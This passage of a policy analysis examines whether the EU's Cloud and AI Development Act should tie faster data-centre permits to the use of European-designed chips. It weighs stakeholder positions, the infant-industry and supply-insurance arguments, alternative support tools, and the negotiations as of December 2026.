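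The State Department made its objection more formally in a cable dated 23 November. In it, Secretary of State Marco Rubio named CADA and a French cloud-security scheme as policies that could shut American companies out of government and critical-infrastructure contracts, according to Hindustan Times' *Rubio tells diplomats to defend law*, which relies on Reuters. He told diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments before 19 December. He argued that Europeans misunderstand the CLOUD Act and that requests for data go through the Justice Department and the courts. This was the fourth time he had instructed diplomats to oppose foreign efforts to regulate or replace large American technology companies. Mathilde Velliet, a researcher quoted in the same report, thinks such campaigns may backfire by confirming European fears about how close those companies are to the Trump administration.

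None of these objections mentions chip origin, which may be because Article 14 requires so little. In that case, objections to the criterion would probably follow if Parliament or the Council made it a requirement.

Trump has also made a threat that could affect the zones more than any WTO case. In November he said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad and would put an enormous tax on those that did, according to Infostart's *Donald Trump súlyos kijelentést tett az adatközpontokról* (2026). The report gives no rate or legal basis for the tax, and it may never happen. If the rate were 10% of construction and equipment costs, the tax would add €400 million to the hypothetical €4 billion site, more than two years of its surplus. A European chip condition would then give an American developer one more reason to build in Texas. The threat does not cover chip sales to European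 operators, so it is compatible with the $40 billion undertaking. If carried out, it would leave Europe buying American accelerators for data centres that it had to finance itself.

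## Should faster permits depend on the chips inside?

A government can reasonably ask developers for something in return for a faster permit, but European chips are an awkward thing to ask for, because developers order chips years after they apply for permits and the European chips that most need customers, large accelerators, are only now reaching the market. The public argument over CADA has mostly been about who owns cloud companies, so many participants' views on chip conditions have to be inferred.

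### Who is on which side

In the November update of his briefing for Parliament, Marcelin reports support from several EU organisations and complaints of discrimination from others, mostly outside the EU. His account is broadly right, but the Europeans also disagree among themselves.

The Commission takes a middle position. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said on 1 December that the aim was to strengthen Europe's ability to act on its own while keeping the single market open and making investment easier, according to Infostart's *megállapodtak a tagállamok a mobil műholdas szolgáltatásokról szóló rendelet általános megközelítéséről* (2026). According to techUK's *Europe's Technology Sovereignty Package* (2026), the Commission favours European chips because Europe has to create customers for advanced chips if it wants companies to invest in making them there. Article 14 turns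 this idea into one optional criterion for the strategic-project label. Arthur Cox lists permit deadlines among the label's benefits, and Jones Day links European-made chips to faster permits, but the Commission's text of Article 14 contains neither the deadlines nor the link.

Others want the law to go further. Just before the Commission published CADA, the Socialists and Democrats, the centre-left group in Parliament, called for ownership rules to accompany support for new computing capacity, according to Agence Europe's *S&D group in European Parliament wants “European ownership criteria”*. Nextcloud, a German company whose software lets organisations host their own files, thinks the proposal isn't ambitious enough and wants it to cover the private sector too, Euronews' *EU's Cloud and AI Development Act gets mixed reception* (2026) reports. Eurosmart, a digital-security industry association,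 welcomes CADA in its position paper *Making CADA Deliver* (2026) and asks for wider duties in critical sectors. These demands concern owners and services, and a rule on hardware would bring a software company like Nextcloud few customers.

EUDCA, the data-centre association, backs both the zones and the strategic-project label, but its June 2026 statement does not mention chips. A chip-origin condition would probably divide its members, which include European and international operators and equipment suppliers. The telecoms operators in Connect Europe dislike confining the faster procedures to zones, because that could create a two-speed system favouring large, centralised sites.

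CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, calls requirements based on corporate origin "discriminatory" and wants technical safeguards instead. It paid for a study in which the think tank ECIPE estimates that CADA would cost €115 billion over ten years, compared with the Commission's upper estimate of €18 billion, according to ITPro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims*. Up to €80 billion of ECIPE's estimate is spillover into the private sector, which depends heavily on whether the Commission uses its power to extend the cloud rules to companies in critical sectors. The study covers cloud services, not chips, but ECIPE attributes 69% of the cost to redesigning and rewriting software, and developers who switched to unfamiliar accelerators would face some of the same work.

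Business groups from Australia, Canada, Japan, the UK and the United States also pressed ministers in June to keep the EU market open, in CCIA's *Joint statement by international industry associations* (2026). Bitkom, which represents Germany's digital industry, takes a softer line. Its *Cloud & AI Development Act* asks for openness to trusted partners "without diluting the framework", and for assurance levels with objective, transparent and verifiable criteria. Article 14's chip criterion has no threshold, so it would not meet that standard.

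Two environmental groups, the European Environmental Bureau and ECOS, opposed the environmental fast track itself. Researchers quoted in the University of Amsterdam's *EU plan for cloud and AI falls short on digital autonomy* (2026) worry about the rapid expansion of data centres and how little attention sustainability and social impact receive. Jan Penfrat of the civil-liberties network European Digital Rights said in The Brussels Times' *'More and more data centres in Belgium' under latest EU plans* that the Commission's plans would give "little to no consideration" to local preferences. A chip-origin condition would not address these objections, because a data centre's effects on its neighbours, such as fan noise, do not depend on who designed its processors.

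### What should a faster permit buy?

Supporters of conditions argue that faster permits are a valuable favour to developers. On the earlier estimate, opening a 100-megawatt site a year sooner is worth about €180 million to its developer. If the state asks for nothing in return, the owners keep that gain, and many European data centres have American owners. According to *Cloud*, the European Pirate Party fears that CADA could strengthen the position of large US companies in this way, since the draft does not restrict who may build.

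Opponents answer that a government can't give the same €100 million grant to two companies, but a planning office that can decide within 12 months can usually do so for every applicant. They argue that making some applicants wait longer, so that faster permits can serve as a reward for others, delays useful buildings and saves the public nothing.

This reply works only while the office has spare capacity. Once eight developers want three plots, or two officials receive ten applications, some applicants have to wait, and choosing by application date isn't obviously better than choosing by public benefit. So the argument depends on what a zone runs short of. Land and power will probably run out before officials' time does, and CADA requires the land to be shared on non-discriminatory terms.

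Chip origin is only one condition a government could attach to faster permits. EUDCA accepts conditions in principle and recommends expedited procedures for "best-in-class" projects with high environmental and efficiency standards. It likes the link to the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive partly because many of the companies already report under it. They would have to do little extra to meet the condition, which makes their support less impressive.

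But there is a better reason to treat efficiency differently from chip origin. Planning authorities exist to weigh a building's effects on its surroundings. An efficient data centre uses less electricity and gives off less heat, so a promise of efficiency is relevant to the permit decision. Choosing an accelerator because it was designed in France doesn't in itself change those effects, and the benefit goes to the chip industry, perhaps in another country.

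### Would early orders make European chips better?

Chip design has high fixed costs. Suppose a company spends €400 million designing an accelerator and writing its software. It must recover €40,000 per chip if it sells 10,000 chips, but only €4,000 if it sells 100,000. Early customers also find faults in the software and show other buyers that someone has taken the risk. Without them, even a company with excellent engineers can be left with expensive, unproven chips. This is the infant-industry argument, which economists have debated since the nineteenth century.

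John Stuart Mill accepted protection for a new industry only if the industry could eventually survive without help. Charles Bastable, an Irish economist, added that its later gains must also exceed the cost of the protection. Bastable's test is hard to meet here. If 8,000 European accelerators, a fifth of those at a 100-megawatt site, ran at half speed, the site would lose about €510 million over five years, on the assumptions used earlier. That is more than the roughly $450 million Axelera has raised since its foundation. It comes to about €64,000 per European chip, enough to cover 80% of the assumed €80,000 price of buying each one outright.

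Supporters can reply that the loss shrinks quickly as the chips improve. At 80% of the speed, the site loses about €215 million, or about €27,000 per chip, including €20 million for adapting software. They can also argue that private investors undervalue the learning, because other European companies benefit when engineers change jobs and take their knowledge with them.

The spillover is plausible, but a permit condition is a poor way to produce it. An operator that installs accelerators only to satisfy a rule may leave them idle, and their designer would then learn nothing from them. Most of the learning about manufacturing would happen at the Asian foundries that make the chips. India's restricted solar auctions are a discouraging precedent, since they had no measurable effect on the sales or patents of the companies that took part.

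European chip designers may find better first customers than the operators of large data centres. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued in her September address to Parliament that Europe doesn't need to develop the most advanced AI to gain the most value from it, and pointed to specialised models for industry, according to *Cloud*. Axelera and VSORA make chips for running finished models, which suits that approach. A car factory or hospital that needs one such model to work reliably could test a new chip on a small scale, whereas the operator of a 100-megawatt site needs hardware that thousands of unknown customers will agree to rent.

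### Insurance against a cut-off

Von der Leyen defended the June package by saying that Europe can't risk depending on others for the technologies that keep hospitals running and energy grids stable. On this view, the extra cost of a European chip is a form of insurance. The buyer pays a little more every year so that a supplier still exists if foreign ones stop delivering.

The policy would help more against an American export ban than against a blockade of Taiwan, because a French designer doesn't need Washington's permission to sell its own product. A blockade would cut off supplies of VSORA's accelerator as well as Nvidia's. Even so, American rules can cover chips that foreign foundries make with American software or equipment. Washington used them in 2020 to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei.

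The supplier must also be able to expand production quickly. A company that sells a few thousand accelerators a year can't replace hundreds of thousands at short notice unless a foundry has free capacity, which is unlikely in a worldwide shortage. Opponents therefore prefer cheaper protection, such as spare parts and contracts with several foreign suppliers, since installed chips would keep working. Supporters answer that spare parts keep old machines running but don't add computing capacity, and that a long export ban would leave Europe several chip generations behind.

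The argument for favouring European chips as insurance against shortages is much stronger for power chips, because the extra cost is tiny and the interruption of Nexperia's exports showed how much damage a shortage can do. But many data centres probably buy European power chips anyway, so the condition might protect a supply that was not at risk.

### Two aims and one tool

The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen argued in the 1950s that a government generally needs at least as many policy tools as it has targets. A chip-origin condition on faster permits is one tool with two targets, building data centres sooner and increasing orders for European chips. Suppose ten 100-megawatt projects apply for the faster procedure, and a rule that a fifth of accelerators must be European persuades two of them to comply. The other eight, totalling 800 megawatts, go back to the slow procedure. The two that comply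 have 77 megawatts of computing each, so European accelerators get a fifth of 154 megawatts, or about 31. If the government loosens the rule to let the other eight use the faster procedure, European chipmakers lose their orders.

Supporters can fairly say that permits already serve many aims, including safety, wildlife protection and noise control. But a developer can usually show in its plans how it will meet those aims, whereas it could only promise to install particular chips.

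A deposit would give the developer some incentive to keep its promise. The developer would pay it on receiving the permit and get it back once auditors had found the European chips in use. But a developer would rather lose a €50 million deposit than spend €510 million keeping the promise, so the deposit would have to be nearly as large as that cost. Few companies would accept those terms to save several months.

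Opponents also expect developers to satisfy a loose rule with European chips that manage power rather than do the computing, or to avoid a strict rule by building elsewhere. Supporters can answer the first objection by proposing that the rule measure the European share in computing performance, but avoidance is harder to prevent. If France alone imposed the condition, a developer could build in Spain. If the whole EU imposed it, the developer could still build in Britain or Norway. Services that need very short response times or storage in the EU would have to stay in the EU, but models could be trained almost anywhere.

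Opponents who fear retaliation can cite the State Department's campaign against CADA's cloud rules as evidence that Washington is paying attention. Supporters reply that the campaign began even though the draft requires almost nothing on chips, so restraint has earned little goodwill, and that the threats work because Europe depends on American hardware. Both points can be true, but a strict chip condition would also be open to legal challenge, and it would add a dispute while producing very few extra orders as long as European accelerators remain scarce.

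### Other ways to help chipmakers

| Tool | Cost | Speed | Ease of checking | Effect on European chipmakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit condition | Nothing in the budget, but up to €510 million of lost computing per site | Orders follow years after the permit | Hard | Large if strict and accepted, close to nothing if loose |
| Direct subsidy | Visible, and the government can cap it | Months to years | Fairly easy, against milestones or deliveries | Pays for designs and factories, but brings no customers by itself |
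| Public purchasing | Higher prices or weaker performance for public bodies | As contracts come up for renewal | Easy, because the buyer can demand records and inspections | Steady orders, limited by what public bodies need |
| Research funding | Small | Slow, with pilot systems due around 2030 | Easy | Better prototypes, few sales |
| Allied supply agreements | Little money, some concessions | Potentially months | Hard, because only a crisis tests them | None, and possibly more competition |

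The permit condition looks cheap only because operators bear the cost instead of the government. A subsidy of €64,000 for each European accelerator would have the same effect on the developer in the example, but Parliament would see the cost and could stop paying when the chips improved. A government could also pay only for chips in use, which would address the problem of idle hardware.

Subsidies for factories have a different weakness, which is that they don't guarantee demand. Intel cancelled a planned €30 billion plant in Magdeburg in 2025, reportedly because demand was weak (German Marshall Fund). Van Lanschot makes the same point about the cloud market. When he presented the draft report, he said European companies are asking for customers, not subsidies, and Key4biz quotes him calling this the heart of the proposal. Public purchasing supplies customers directly, and it can start small.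 But CADA gives European hardware very few points, and Irion and Warso doubt that the purchasing rules will change much even for cloud services.

The EU could accept that it depends on other countries for chips and use agreements with allies to make that dependence safer. Governments might promise to warn each other before restricting exports, or to share supplies in a shortage. The German Marshall Fund sees the partnerships planned in Chips Act 2.0 as one possible route. It also warns that future AI models may need fewer chips, a risk for anyone building an industry around today's demand. The objection to relying on allies is that a US export rule, issued in January 2025 and later withdrawn, would have capped chip sales to several EU countries that were already US allies.

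Conditions on permits are attractive partly because all the alternatives except the supply agreements need public money. The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, trade unions and civil-society groups, welcomes CADA in its opinion *Cloud and AI Development Act*. But it wants the financing "secured rather than assumed", with protected funding in the EU's next long-term budget, which governments have not yet settled.

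### The negotiations up to December 2026

Two parliamentary committees share responsibility for CADA. Solier, a Spanish member of the European Conservatives and Reformists, leads for the industry, research and energy committee, and van Lanschot, a Dutch Green, for the internal market committee. They presented their joint draft report on 11 November, and the committees were due to discuss it on 1 December.

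The two negotiators' requests on the data-centre articles concern simpler permits, host communities and sustainability. Their work on European industry focuses on public purchasing and the cloud rules. Matheson reports that they don't want to discourage foreign investment, so they are unlikely to add a strict chip-origin condition. techUK's list of changes that matter to British companies doesn't mention chip origin, although a new condition on Articles 10 to 14 would have belonged there. Other members can still propose amendments, so the Socialists and Democrats could try to add their ownership criteria, but techUK thinks even the negotiators' own proposals are unlikely to survive in full.

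National officials in the Council were due to begin with a Commission presentation on 16 June, according to the Council of the European Union's *Notice of Meeting and Provisional Agenda* (2026). By 1 December they had a draft text but no agreed position. TASR's *Ministerstvo* reports that ministers meeting that day agreed a position on satellite services but only took note of a progress report on CADA.

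Judging by their public remarks, the governments have priorities other than chips. Slovakia wants smaller countries to have fair access to investment and computing power, and is coordinating its position with Poland, Hungary and Czechia. Greece asked for faster permits, an even spread of data centres and "sovereignty without isolationism", according to Newsit's *Παπαστεργίου* (2026). Key4biz's *CADA, ecco cosa non piace alle big tech* reports that a senior Italian official told a parliamentary hearing that the negotiations must clarify how the law fits with national and local powers. A condition that rewarded French or Dutch chip designers would do little for any of these aims, and might make it harder for a smaller country to attract its first large site.

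techUK's account of the draft report gives no date for a vote. The 2023 Chips Act offers a rough guide, since its committee vote came about eleven months after the Commission's proposal and the law took effect after about nineteen. At that pace, the committees would vote on CADA around May 2027, the law would take effect around the start of 2028, and governments would have to designate their first zones by the middle of that year. Parliament and the Council would have to settle any chip-origin condition during 2027, before most European accelerators have a record in large data centres.
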